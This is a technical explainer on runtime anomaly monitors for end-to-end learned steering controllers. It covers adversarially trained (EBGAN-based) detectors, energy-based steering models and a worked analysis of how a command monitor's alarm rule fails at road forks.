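# Adversarially trained anomaly detectors for monitoring learned controllers at run time

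## What does a runtime monitor for a learned controller do?

A learned controller is a trained model that turns sensor input into control commands for an actuator, such as a steering motor. A runtime monitor watches a system while it operates and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. Engineers pair the two because a learned controller can fail without any outward sign. For example, a neural network that steers a car from camera images produces a number for every image, and a wrong number has the same form as a right one. One proposed monitor is a second neural network, trained against a generator of false examples, that scores how plausible each command is given the image.

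### The control loop

*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes DAVE-2, a well-known learned controller from the chip maker NVIDIA. DAVE-2 steers a car "end to end", meaning that a single network computes the steering command u directly from the pixels of x, an image from one front-facing camera. The wheels turn, the car moves, and the camera takes the next image from the car's new position. DAVE-2 ran at 30 images a second. Its command u was the inverse of the turning radius, with negative values for a left turn, zero for straight ahead and positive values for a right turn.

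The engineers had recorded about 72 hours of human driving. Without using any labels for road edges, they adjusted the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between its command and the human driver's for the same image.

Because each command helps to determine the next image, errors compound. A slightly wrong command puts the car slightly off centre, the next image differs a little from anything a careful driver recorded, and the next command is likely to be worse. Bojarski and colleagues reported that, for this reason, a car trained only on recordings of human driving would slowly drift off the road. They added shifted and rotated images, each with a command that would bring the car back within two seconds.

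They also looked inside the network while it processed a picture of a forest with no road in it. The first layers contained mostly noise, but the last layer has a single output and returns a steering value for a forest just as it does for a motorway. Cai and Koutsoukos write in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) that typical deep networks cannot properly estimate whether an input resembles their training data.

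End-to-end driving has since reached ordinary customers. In *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) place the turning point at version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, released in 2024, in which one network replaced everything between the cameras and the actuators. Their account is favourable to the industry, but it acknowledges that the driver carries the risk in the supervised versions and must watch the road continuously and take over at once if the car hesitates or does something unexpected. The driver is therefore the runtime monitor, a role that something else must fill in a car without a driver.

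### Why testing before deployment leaves gaps

Showing by testing alone that a self-driving car is safe enough to run without a monitor could take hundreds of millions of miles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates the distance. Let R be the probability that a car completes one mile without a failure. After n failure-free miles, a tester can claim a reliability of at least R with confidence C = 1 − Rⁿ, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R). American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that a car is no worse would take 275 million miles without a fatal crash, or about 12.5 years of non-stop driving for 100 cars at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the car's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. Injuries and minor crashes are far more common, so a few million failure-free miles would be enough to show the same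 for those.

Mileages of this order are no longer out of reach for a company that already has thousands of cars on the road. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reports that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has data from over 170 million driverless miles. But Waymo's recalls show that even a very large mileage can leave a whole type of situation uncovered. The same article reports a recall of 3,791 cars whose software might let them slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes two more, over closed freeway lanes and over police officers directing traffic by hand. These recalls do not measure how often steering networks like DAVE-2 fail, because Waymo's cars combine cameras with lidar and radar and are not steered by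 networks of that sort.

Collecting more driving data has limited value because most of it repeats what is already there. According to *Dash2Sim* (2026), a work on driving simulation, each extra hour from a fleet consists mostly of common scenes. Its example of a less common scene is road works, which often combine unusual objects, lane closures that contradict the map, and workers waving cars through. Liu and Feng (2024) report in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that, in the data used to train a car to recognise its surroundings, ordinary cases often outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one, while the usual methods for handling imbalanced data work at ratios below about a thousand to one. Every improvement in safety also makes the remaining failures rarer, and so harder to learn from.

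Testers also can't try only the hardest situations and assume the controller will handle easier ones. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that a car that copes with a crowded junction may still fail at the same junction with fewer cars.

Nebot and Berrio Perez are more hopeful. They argue that networks trained on millions of hours of driving respond sensibly to things like construction zones, and that further training on simulated rare events can make them drive better than humans, although they grant that the realism of the simulation limits the gain. They may well be right that failures will become rarer, but a monitor still has to predict when the next failure will happen, which no one can work out from the failure rate alone.

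### What a monitor can check

*Adversarial Learning-Based On-Line Anomaly Monitoring for Assured Autonomy* (Patel, Saridena and colleagues, 2018) lists the four sources of trouble that recur in the literature.

A learned controller may encounter unfamiliar surroundings. Engineers call the resulting input out-of-distribution, meaning that it comes from a different source than the training data. Cai and Koutsoukos produced such input in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, by increasing the rain, which can distort a network's estimate of the distance to an obstacle enough to cause a collision. A sensor may also break, so that the camera delivers a frozen or smeared picture of an ordinary street. Or somebody may tamper with the scene. In *Deep-RBF Networks for Anomaly Detection in Automotive Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021), Burruss, Ramakrishna and Dubey laid a black line across the track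 of a one-tenth-scale car that ran on DAVE-2's network, and the car crashed. Finally, actuation may fail, so that the vehicle does not carry out a correct command. This can happen on a slippery road or after an electrical or mechanical failure.

A monitor can look for these problems in the input, the command or the vehicle's response. An input monitor checks whether the input resembles the training data. In Burruss and colleagues' diagram, the camera image goes to the controller and the monitor at the same time, and the monitor checks the image without using the command. A command monitor checks whether the command fits the image. A response monitor uses the command and the images that follow it to check whether the vehicle's response fits the command. Patel and colleagues built monitors for the command and the response, and write the two relations as x → u and u → x. They expect the command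 check to catch problems that start in the surroundings, the sensors or an attack, and the response check to catch slippery roads and failed subsystems.

Suppose a car approaches a right-hand bend on a dry, familiar road, and the controller commands it to go straight. A familiarity check passes because the image is ordinary, and a response check passes because the car goes straight as commanded. Only a comparison of the command with the image can reveal the fault. If the road is icy and the controller commands the right turn, the command fits the image but the car slides straight on, so only the response check fails. Patel and colleagues built their adversarially trained detector to compare the command with the image, and that comparison is the main subject here.

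### Scores and alarms

A learned monitor usually reduces whatever it checks to one number, an anomaly score, which should be low for normal cases and high for unusual ones. Computing this score requires a model of what is normal.

The simplest such model to picture is the autoencoder, a network whose first half compresses an image into a short list of numbers and whose second half rebuilds the image from that list. The list is too short to hold every detail, so training pushes the network to keep what the training images have in common. It therefore tends to rebuild other kinds of images badly. The difference between the original and the rebuilt image, called the reconstruction error, can serve as the anomaly score. Cai and Koutsoukos note that designers train autoencoders for a task other than finding anomalies and assume that the network will rebuild familiar images better.

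A generative model learns the distribution of its training data so that it can produce new samples of the same kind, such as road scenes that nobody photographed or, given an image, steering commands like those drivers gave in similar places. A monitor uses what the model has learned about normal data as a standard for judging new cases, and has little use for the samples themselves. A variational autoencoder, for example, maps an image to a probability distribution over short lists of numbers rather than to a single list. Cai and Koutsoukos can therefore generate several near-copies of one camera image and score each of them, which makes the result more stable. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which two networks train against each other, are also generative models. Burruss and colleagues, who propose building the monitor into the controller itself, object that a separate network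 of either type adds computing load and delay, and that GANs are hard to train.

The monitor raises an alarm when a score reaches a threshold, which someone has to choose. The invented counts below are for a monitor that has scored 1,000 normal moments of driving and 50 bad ones.

| Anomaly score | Normal moments | Bad moments |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 900 | 5 |
| From 1 to just under 2 | 90 | 15 |
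| 2 or more | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 |

With the threshold at 2, ten of the 1,000 normal moments trigger an alarm, a false-alarm rate of 1%. Twenty of the 50 bad moments trigger no alarm, a miss rate of 40%. Lowering the threshold to 1 cuts the miss rate to 10% but raises the false-alarm rate to 10%, and no change to the threshold can lower both rates at once.

Researchers often compare monitors by their AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that the monitor gives a random bad case a worse score than a random normal one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The counts in the table give an AUROC of about 0.93.

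A monitor with a high AUROC could still be useless on a road. A camera at 30 images a second delivers 108,000 images an hour, so a monitor that judged each image separately with a false-alarm rate of 1% would raise more than a thousand false alarms an hour. If one image in 100,000 were truly bad, nearly every alarm would be false. The AUROC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on how common bad cases are. Partly for this reason, Cai and Koutsoukos pool evidence from several consecutive images instead of acting on single ones. Burruss and colleagues set their threshold empirically to keep false alarms down.

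### Anomalies, hazards and what follows an alarm

In the table, "bad" could mean anomalous or hazardous. An anomaly is an input, command or response unlike the data taken as normal. A hazard is a situation that can lead to harm. The two often occur together, but either can occur without the other.

A hot-air balloon hanging low over a straight, empty road is anomalous but not hazardous, because few training sets contain one and the correct command is still to drive straight on. A situation can also be hazardous without being anomalous. Suppose the drivers who recorded the training data habitually cut across the centre line on a blind bend. A controller that copies them could hit an oncoming lorry head on. Both the image and the command would be typical of the training data, so a monitor that learned what is normal from the same recordings has no basis for raising an alarm.

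A published miss rate therefore depends on what the testers counted as bad. If they counted odd commands, it measures how well the monitor finds odd commands, and a link to crashes still has to be shown. Even a correctly detected anomaly can be harmless, since a high score may come from a rare but legitimate example of the conditions the controller was trained for. Some monitors look for hazards directly instead of anomalies. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), a work on monitoring driving models, mentions systems that check a planned path against the predicted movements of other road users.

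After an alarm, another controller or a person can take over, or the system can stop. Cai and Koutsoukos envisage switching to a different control architecture or to human supervision, while the hazard monitors in *Drive the Thoughts* hand over to a simpler, better-understood fallback controller. Burruss and colleagues gave their small car a network that could reject an image, and the car detected the black line and stopped safely. Their detector needed 44 milliseconds. A human takeover is slower. In their simulations, Bojarski and colleagues allowed six seconds for a person to retake control, re-centre the car and restart the self-steering, and a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers more than 80 metres in that time.

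## How does adversarial training produce an anomaly score?

Recordings of careful driving contain almost no wrong commands. A controller can learn by copying these recordings, but a classifier needs examples of both right and wrong commands to learn to tell them apart. In adversarial training, a network called the generator supplies the missing examples by producing false commands, and the classifier, called the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from the recorded ones. The discriminator's output can then serve as an anomaly score.

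### Making the bad examples

A discriminator would learn little about slightly wrong steering angles if its false commands were drawn at random. Random angles would take less work to produce, but most would be wildly wrong, so the discriminator could reject nearly all of them. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) describe a similar problem in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. They write that when an older technique takes its false samples from a fixed noise distribution, learning slows dramatically once the model is roughly right about even a few of the variables. Their paper introduced the GAN, in which the false samples get better during training.

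The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into a sample, which here is a steering command. The discriminator D takes a command u and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that u came from the recordings. Training alternates between the two networks. In one step, the training program draws a batch of recorded commands and a batch of generated ones, and adjusts D's weights to raise its output for the recorded commands and lower it for the generated ones. In the next step, it leaves D alone and adjusts G's weights so that D's output for generated commands goes up. Both steps act on a single quantity, which D's training increases and G's training decreases:

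V(D, G) = mean[log D(u)] + mean[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first mean is taken over recorded commands and the second over generated ones. Early in training, G's output is poor and D rejects it with near certainty, so the second term gives G almost no gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggest training G to increase log D(G(z)) instead, which has the same end point.

Now suppose that G stays fixed and D trains until it cannot improve. Let p(u) be the share of the recorded commands that equal u, and q(u) the share of the generated ones. If D outputs y for the command u, that command contributes p(u) log y + q(u) log(1 − y) to V. Setting the derivative p(u)/y − q(u)/(1 − y) to zero gives the best output:

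D*(u) = p(u) / (p(u) + q(u))

With only three possible commands and invented shares, the scores come out as follows.

| Command | Recorded share p | Generated share q | D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Straight | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| Right | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.25 |

A low D* marks a command as suspect, so a monitor could raise an alarm when D* falls below a threshold such as 0.5. But the score depends on the generator as well as on the recordings. If the generator produced the three commands with shares of 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05, a left turn would score 0.67 and going straight only 0.47 with the same recordings.

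The formula is also undefined for a command that neither the drivers nor the generator ever produced, because it becomes 0/0. Goodfellow and colleagues note that D does not need to be defined there, which is harmless for their purpose of making realistic samples. But a monitor may well encounter such a command, for example a violent swerve on a motorway, and the score is then whatever the network happens to output. The generator therefore has to produce the wrong commands that the monitor should catch, yet its training only moves it towards the right ones. It may also collapse, so that many values of z lead to the same sample and D trains against a very narrow set of false examples.

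### Energy instead of probability

The discriminator doesn't have to output a probability. In the energy-based GAN (EBGAN) of Zhao, Mathieu and LeCun (2017), in *Energy-Based Generative Adversarial Networks*, it outputs an energy, a single number that should be low for real data and high for everything else. The direction of the score is therefore reversed, and a high D(u) now marks a suspect command. The discriminator and the generator each have a loss, which training reduces:

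Discriminator loss = D(u) + max(0, m − D(G(z)))

Generator loss = D(G(z))

The margin m is a positive number that the designer chooses. Suppose m is 10, a recorded command has an energy of 1 and a generated command has an energy of 4. The discriminator's loss is 1 + (10 − 4) = 7, and training can reduce it by lowering the energy of the recorded command or raising that of the generated one. Once the generated command reaches an energy of 10, the second term is zero and raising the energy further does not reduce the loss. The generator, by contrast, is trained to produce commands to which the discriminator gives a low energy. Zhao and colleagues call the generated samples contrastive samples because they raise the energy away from the real data.

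Choosing m takes some trial and error. Zhao and colleagues found that a very large margin makes training unstable, while a very small one tends to make the generator leave out some kinds of sample. They recommend first training the discriminator alone on real data, then starting the search for m near the loss at which it settles. They used margins of 10 for handwritten digits, 20 for faces and 80 for most of their pictures of bedrooms and animals. An energy of 15 therefore can't be interpreted on its own, and every detector of this type needs its own alarm threshold.

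Zhao and colleagues built the discriminator as an autoencoder and used its reconstruction error as the energy. Usually, an autoencoder's short internal code keeps it from copying every input equally well. In an EBGAN, the generated samples prevent this, because the autoencoder is trained to give them a high reconstruction error. The autoencoder also gets more information from each example than a classifier, which learns only "real" or "false".

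Two experiments by Zhao and colleagues bear on how much the contrastive samples help. In the first, they trained 512 EBGANs and 6,144 ordinary GANs with different settings on handwritten digits, and the EBGANs produced good digits more reliably. This is evidence about the generator, which is discarded after a monitor is trained. The second experiment is more relevant to monitoring. They trained a digit classifier with only 100 labelled examples, and its error rate fell from 1.36% to 1.04% when it also served as the discriminator of an EBGAN. They gradually reduced the margin to zero during this training because the energy becomes flat if the two networks reach their theoretical end point. *Calibrating Energy-Based Generative Adversarial Networks* (Dai, Almahairi and colleagues, 2017) confirms this flattening, which a later section examines.

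### From a normal command to a normal command here

A discriminator that receives only the command can learn which commands are common, but it must also receive the camera image x to learn which ones fit the road ahead.

Researchers call this conditioning. Goodfellow and colleagues describe it in one line as an extension of their method: give the extra information to both the generator and the discriminator. The generator then produces a command for a particular image, and the discriminator judges the pair. The best discriminator has the same form as before, with shares that now depend on the image:

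D*(u | x) = p(u | x) / (p(u | x) + q(u | x))

Suppose x shows a right-hand bend, where drivers' shares of left, straight and right commands are 0.02, 0.08 and 0.90. If the generator's shares are still 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the scores are 0.06, 0.17 and 0.75. The change of image has lowered the score for going straight from 0.67 to 0.17.

The EBGAN losses change in the same way, to D(x, u) + max(0, m − D(x, G(x, z))) for the discriminator and D(x, G(x, z)) for the generator. Zhao and colleagues left the conditional version to future work. Patel and colleagues' command monitor is an EBGAN conditioned on the camera image. While the car is driving, such a monitor needs only the discriminator, which scores the controller's command in one pass.

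A recording holds one command per image, and almost no image occurs twice, so the share of each command for a given image can't be counted directly. The network has to combine what drivers did in similar places, and its score rests on little evidence where the recordings contain few such places.

### Scores that use the generator

Most early work on anomaly detection with GANs scored images without any command and also used the generator at run time. *Anomaly detection with Wasserstein GAN* (2018) points out that a generator gives no score by itself, because its output is a sample. Researchers had to derive a score from how closely the generator could imitate the image.

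Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks to Guide Marker Discovery*, did this by searching. Their method, AnoGAN, was to their knowledge the first use of a GAN for detecting anomalies. They trained a GAN on a million small patches from scans of healthy retinas. To score a new patch x, AnoGAN starts from a random z and takes 500 steps, each of which changes z a little to reduce

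A(x) = 0.9 · Σ|x − G(z)| + 0.1 · Σ|f(x) − f(G(z))|

The first sum compares the patch with the generated one pixel by pixel. The second compares the values f that the two patches produce in an inner layer of the discriminator. The anomaly score is the value of A(x) after the last step. The generator has learned to produce only patches of healthy tissue, so even its closest match to a diseased patch should differ visibly.

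Schlegl and colleagues tested AnoGAN on 8,192 patches, some of which contained fluid from retinal disease. It reached an AUROC of 0.89. The discriminator's output alone reached only 0.72, and at a false-alarm rate of about 10% it missed nearly half of the diseased patches. A monitor that relies on the discriminator alone may also miss many anomalies. However, AnoGAN's discriminator computed a probability from an image, so the result does not directly apply to one that computes an energy from a command and an image together.

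Searching for z is far too slow for a car. In *Efficient GAN-Based Anomaly Detection*, Zenati, Foo and colleagues (2018) found that it took about 6.7 seconds for one batch of handwritten digits. They cut this to 8 milliseconds by training an encoder together with the GAN to find a suitable z in a single pass. Their score again combined the reconstruction error with a term from the discriminator. On records of network traffic, their best version had an average F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, of 0.937, the same as an earlier method without adversarial training.

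Later versions changed what the score compares. *Adversarially Learned Anomaly Detection* (Zenati, Romain and colleagues, 2018) computes the reconstruction error from features learned in adversarial training instead of from pixels. *GANomaly* (Akcay, Atapour-Abarghouei and Breckon, 2018) compresses an image into a short code, rebuilds the image, and compresses the rebuilt image again. The score is the distance between the two codes. *A Survey on GANs for Anomaly Detection* (2019) reports that GANomaly was more accurate and faster than the encoder method of 2018. f-AnoGAN (2019) added an encoder to AnoGAN. According to *GANetic Loss for Generative Adversarial Networks with a Focus on Medical Applications* (2024), it trains the GAN first and the encoder afterwards, both on healthy images.

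These methods had succeeded mostly on simple or uniform images. Habib, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Towards exploring adversarial learning for anomaly detection in complex driving scenes*, tried GANomaly on Berkeley DeepDrive, a large collection of photographs of real driving scenes. They first nearly matched its published results on handwritten digits. Then they trained it on 6,239 street scenes without riders, bicycles, motorcycles or trains, and tested whether it would flag scenes that contained them. One version of the score flagged 3 of 957 such scenes. With another, precision and sensitivity were both about 0.50. The generator rebuilt a motorcycle as cleanly as the rest of the street, even though it had never trained on one, so there was no difference to measure.

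The test was harsh in some respects, because some scenes were labelled "train" although no train was visible, and a few trains looked much like buildings. Habib and colleagues reached 96.3% accuracy by rescaling the scores of normal and unusual scenes separately, but this requires knowing in advance which scenes are unusual. They concluded that GANomaly had failed on driving scenes.

### What has replaced GANs for scoring images

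Researchers who look for anomalies in images now mostly use diffusion models or features from pretrained networks. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data step by step. In *Anomaly Detection and Generation with Diffusion Models*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute the rise of diffusion models mainly to stable training, which avoids the collapse that can leave a GAN's generator with only a few kinds of output. They describe three ways to get an anomaly score from a diffusion model. The simplest adds noise to an image, lets the model remove it and measures how much the result differs from the original. The others use the model's estimate of how probable the image is, or how steeply that probability changes around it. Liu and colleagues warn that computing the probability for large images takes a lot of computation and is prone to error.

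The other approach needs little new training. A network already trained on a huge, general collection of images turns each part of a picture into a list of features, and the anomaly score is the distance between those features and the features of normal pictures. PatchCore is a well-known example. *Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line* (2026) notes that a distance between features is harder to interpret than a visible reconstruction error.

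Detectors differ less in accuracy than the shift in their popularity suggests. *GLAD* (2024), which proposes a diffusion method, compares several detectors on four collections of photographs of industrial products. Its method averages an AUROC of 98.4%, compared with 98.3% for another diffusion method, 95.9% for the GAN-based OCR-GAN and 93.9% for PatchCore. On the most widely used collection, PatchCore reaches 99.1%, and *PatchFlow* (2026), which adds another model on top of the kind of features PatchCore uses, reports 99.28%.

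The newer methods score near 100% on factory products but have not solved the problem. *A Multi-Source Ultrasound Benchmark Revealing the Limits of Contemporary Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) tested whether current methods can mark diseased tissue in ultrasound images. PatchCore did best, with pixel-level AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.83, but its best F1 ranged from 0.18 to 0.40.

These comparisons cover only images, and none tests whether a command fits an image. A GAN's generator is useful when there are too many possible false samples to list, as with images. A steering command is a single number, so a program can list the alternatives, and a monitor that checks commands against images may not need a GAN.

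### Training an energy without a generator

Balesni, Tampuu and Matiisen (2023), in *Controlling Steering with Energy-Based Models*, used such a list to steer a real car. Their network takes a camera image x and a steering-wheel angle u and outputs an energy E(x, u). For each image it scores 512 evenly spaced angles between about −250 and 250 degrees, roughly one degree apart. In training it also scores u₀, the angle the human driver chose. The loss for one image is

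L = −log [ exp(−E(x, u₀)) / Σ exp(−E(x, uᵢ)) ]

where the sum runs over all the candidates and the recorded angle. The fraction turns the energies into shares that add up to 1, and training raises the share of the recorded angle by lowering its energy relative to the others. When driving, the car takes the candidate with the lowest energy. The part of the network that processes the image runs only once per image, so scoring hundreds of candidates adds little work.

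The list avoids the weakness of random false commands because the loss compares every recorded angle with its close neighbours at every step. In the three-command example, if drivers go left, straight and right with shares of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, training gives energies such as 2.30, 0.22 and 2.30, which the fraction in the loss turns back into the same shares. Unlike in a GAN, these energies do not depend on q, so the score does not shift when a generator changes.

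A monitor could use the same network to score a command from another controller, but it should not apply one threshold to the raw energy across images. Training does not determine whether the energies for an image are high or low overall, because adding 5 to all of them leaves the loss unchanged. The shares do not have this problem, since adding the same amount to every energy does not change them.

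Balesni and colleagues built the network to steer a car and did not test it as a monitor. They trained it on 460 kilometres of driving on Estonian rally roads, mostly gravel, and compared it with three other models that had nearly the same architecture: a regression model that outputs one steering angle, a classification model that chooses among 512 ranges of angles, and a mixture density network that outputs several possible angles with a weight for each. In the test, the car drove a 4.3-kilometre road in both directions at up to 40 kilometres an hour with a safety driver. The models controlled only the steering.

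| Model | Interventions per run | Jerkiness of commands (degrees per second) | Swerves towards side roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-based | 2.33 | 166 | 44% |
| Regression | 1.66 | 49 | 89% |
| Classification | 3.00 | 211 | 44% |
| Mixture density | 3.66 | 35 | 33% |

The regression model needed the fewest interventions, but the margin is small. Each average comes from three runs of about 20 minutes. Balesni and colleagues did four runs per model and dropped the worst to allow for bad weather and differences between safety drivers. The energy-based model needed 4, 1 and 2 interventions in its three runs, and the regression model needed 2, 2 and 1. In VISTA, a simulator that replays real drives from shifted viewpoints, the regression model had no crashes, while the energy-based model averaged 1.67.

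The swerves come from only nine passes per model, at three places where a side road joins the main one. They fit a known weakness of regression, which is that if some drivers in the recordings turn off and others go straight, a model that must output one angle tends towards an angle in between that nobody drove. An energy function can give low energy to two separate angles, and at one junction the network gave lower energy to both a left turn and going straight. A monitor that can do this would not raise a false alarm when the controller takes a legitimate turn. It also could not tell that the controller had left the intended route, unless it received the route as input.

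The jerkiness is less encouraging for a monitor, because it means the angle with the lowest energy jumped between images taken a fraction of a second apart. An anomaly score from the same energies would probably be noisy too. Balesni and colleagues suspected that the training was too strict, since it raises the energy of an angle one degree from the recorded one, even though that angle is an equally good command. When they gave partial credit to angles within about five degrees of the recorded one, the jerkiness of the commands fell by two thirds, but interventions rose to 4.66 per run.

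Listing the alternatives is practical because steering is a single number. With 512 values each for steering and braking, there are 262,144 pairs to score for every image, and a planned path described by ten such numbers has far too many variants to list. A monitor for commands with that many variants needs some way to choose which false examples to train on, such as a generator.

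## How is a steering command checked against the camera image?

A steering command is a single number, so a monitor can score a range of alternatives to the one the controller chose. Patel and colleagues at New York University used this idea in their 2018 command monitor, which finds the steering command that best fits each camera image and raises an alarm if the controller's command is too far from it. Their response monitor uses the change in the camera's view to estimate which command the vehicle carried out, then compares that estimate with the command the vehicle was given.

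Both monitors were designed for an unmanned ground vehicle that a learned controller steers end to end. The vehicle carries cameras and lidar, a laser-based distance sensor, but the monitors use only camera images and steering commands.

### The command check

Patel and colleagues call the command monitor a controller-focused anomaly monitor (CFAM). It is the discriminator of a conditional EBGAN, so it assigns an energy to each pair of camera image x and steering command u.

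The discriminator and the generator both first turn the image into a list of numbers. They scale it to 128 by 128 pixels with three colour channels and pass it through six convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters over its input and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. These filters cover 4 by 4 positions and move two positions at a time, so each layer halves the width and height. The number of filters doubles with each layer, from 8 in the first to 256 in the sixth. The sixth layer therefore produces 256 maps of 2 by 2 values, or 1,024 numbers.

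The generator expands its random numbers z into a list of the same length and adds the two lists. It passes the sum through another layer, in which every output depends on every input, and then to a single output that gives a steering command between −1 and 1. The discriminator also ends in a single output, its predicted steering command. Its energy is the squared difference between this prediction and the command it received.

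The two networks train together with the conditional EBGAN losses. Patel and colleagues do not report the margin m, but it must be small. Two numbers between −1 and 1 differ by at most 2, so the energy cannot exceed 4 and could not reach the margins of 10 to 80 that Zhao and colleagues used for images.

A monitor could simply raise an alarm when the energy of the controller's command is high. CFAM instead takes three steps:

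1. It computes the energy of N equally spaced commands across the steering range.
2. It finds the command with the lowest energy.
3. It measures the distance from that command to the controller's command, called the deviation, and raises an alarm if the deviation exceeds a threshold.

For example, suppose the image shows a right-hand bend and the discriminator gives these invented energies.

| Steering command (positive is right) | Energy |
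|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.137 |
| −0.1 | 0.073 |
| 0 | 0.029 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 0.2 | 0.001 |

The energy is lowest at a steering command of 0.2. If the controller commands the vehicle to go straight, with u = 0, the deviation is 0.2, which exceeds the threshold of 0.1 and triggers an alarm. If it commands 0.15, the deviation is 0.05 and there is no alarm.

Energies have no fixed scale, but the deviation used in this rule is in the same unit as the steering command, so an engineer can judge whether a threshold of 0.1 is sensible for a particular vehicle. However, the rule considers only which command has the lowest energy, and ignores how much higher the energy of the controller's command is.

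### What the definition of the energy implies

The definition of the energy as a squared difference has a consequence that Patel and colleagues do not discuss. The algebra that follows is not in their paper. Suppose that the discriminator's prediction depends on the image alone, and call it f(x). Then

D(u, x) = (u − f(x))²

For any one image, f(x) is a fixed number, so the energy curve is a parabola with its lowest point at u = f(x). The energies in the table come from this formula with f(x) = 0.17. There is no need to search a grid for the lowest point, because the network has already computed it. If g(x) is the controller's command and τ is the threshold, then, apart from rounding to the grid, the monitor raises an alarm when

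|g(x) − f(x)| > τ

Two networks predict a steering command from the same image, and the monitor raises an alarm when their predictions differ by more than a threshold τ.

An ordinary steering network could do the same job. An engineer could train a second network like DAVE-2 on the same recordings and compare its output with the controller's, without any generator. The generator would be worth its trouble only if it made f(x) more accurate, and the algebra suggests that it does not. Let u be the recorded command for an image and v the generated one. While the energy of v is below the margin, the discriminator's loss is

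(u − f)² + m − (v − f)² = u² − v² + m − 2f(u − v)

The two f² terms cancel, so if the recorded command u is greater than the generated command v, the loss keeps falling as the prediction f increases, even past u. Training therefore pushes f away from v, while the generator's training moves v towards f. Both networks can settle only when v and f equal the average recorded command for that image, which is also what a network that minimises the ordinary squared error predicts. On this reading, adversarial training gives at best the prediction that plain regression gives directly.

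However, Patel and colleagues leave open whether the prediction also depends on u. They describe it as driven by the image, which supports the formula above. But they also write that the last layers of both networks process a sum of vectors. In the generator, one vector comes from the image and the other from z. The discriminator has no z, so its second vector would have to come from the command. Its energy would then be

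D(u, x) = (u − h(u, x))²

where h(u, x) is the network's attempt to rebuild the command with the help of the image. This is much closer to Zhao and colleagues' design, in which the discriminator is an autoencoder. The energy is low wherever the network rebuilds the command well, and the curve can have almost any shape. The search over a grid also makes more sense on this reading, since it would be unnecessary for a parabola.

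The generator is far more important on the second reading, where the network receives u. Such a network can bring the energy of every recorded command to zero by copying its input to its output, whatever the image shows. An image autoencoder prevents this with a short internal code, but a steering command is only one number and fits easily into a list of 1,024. Only the generated commands, whose energy training raises, discourage copying. Adversarial training may therefore be essential to this monitor or nearly useless, depending on whether the network receives u, which the description does not specify.

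A comparison with a plain regression network would have shown how much the generator contributes in practice. The 2018 paper does not include one.

### A fork in the road

The difference between the two readings is largest where drivers have a real choice. Suppose the road splits around a concrete divider. In the recordings, half the drivers steer −0.3 to take the left branch and half steer +0.3 to take the right. If the prediction depends on the image alone, the average squared error is

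½(−0.3 − f)² + ½(0.3 − f)² = 0.09 + f²

This is lowest at f = 0, a command that no driver gave and that leads straight into the divider. With a threshold of 0.2, the monitor gets all three cases wrong.

| Command | Energy | Deviation | Alarm at a threshold of 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3, left branch | 0.09 | 0.3 | Yes |
| 0, into the divider | 0 | 0 | No |
| +0.3, right branch | 0.09 | 0.3 | Yes |

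Raising the threshold above 0.3 removes the two false alarms, but the command to drive into the divider still passes at any threshold because its deviation is zero. A controller trained by regression on the same recordings would also tend towards 0 at this fork, so it could issue the one command that causes a crash without the monitor flagging it.

Choices like this also occur on roads without forks. The outdoor recordings that Patel and colleagues used show some drivers staying in their lane and others changing lanes, presumably sometimes on similar stretches of road. Their indoor recordings come from corridors with obstacles in changing positions, and a vehicle can often pass an obstacle on either side.

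To handle a fork, the energy needs two low points with higher energy between them. This is possible if the network takes both the image and the command as input, as in the steering model of Balesni and colleagues and the second reading of CFAM. *Implicit Behavioral Cloning* (2021) argues more generally that a controller that chooses the command with the lowest learned energy can represent functions that jump suddenly or have several correct outputs for one input.

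A better energy function would not be enough, because CFAM's alarm rule measures deviation from a single best command. Suppose a network gives the left branch an energy of 0.02, the divider 0.50 and the right branch 0.03. The left branch has the lowest energy, so the right branch has a deviation of 0.6, twice that of driving into the divider. The monitor would raise a false alarm for every car that turned right.

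A rule that compares energies instead of commands avoids this:

alarm if E(x, u) − min E(x, ·) > threshold

Here min E(x, ·) is the lowest energy of any command for that image. The left branch, the divider and the right branch now score 0, 0.48 and 0.01, so a threshold of 0.1 flags only the divider. Subtracting the lowest energy also removes any constant that training has added to all the energies for an image.

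The second rule can also depend on how much freedom a driver has. A steering error of 0.1 may lead to a collision in a narrow corridor but hardly matters in an empty car park. A learned energy can rise steeply with steering error in the corridor and gently in the car park. By contrast, a parabola of the form (u − f(x))² has the same width for every image, and a threshold on the deviation allows the same error everywhere.

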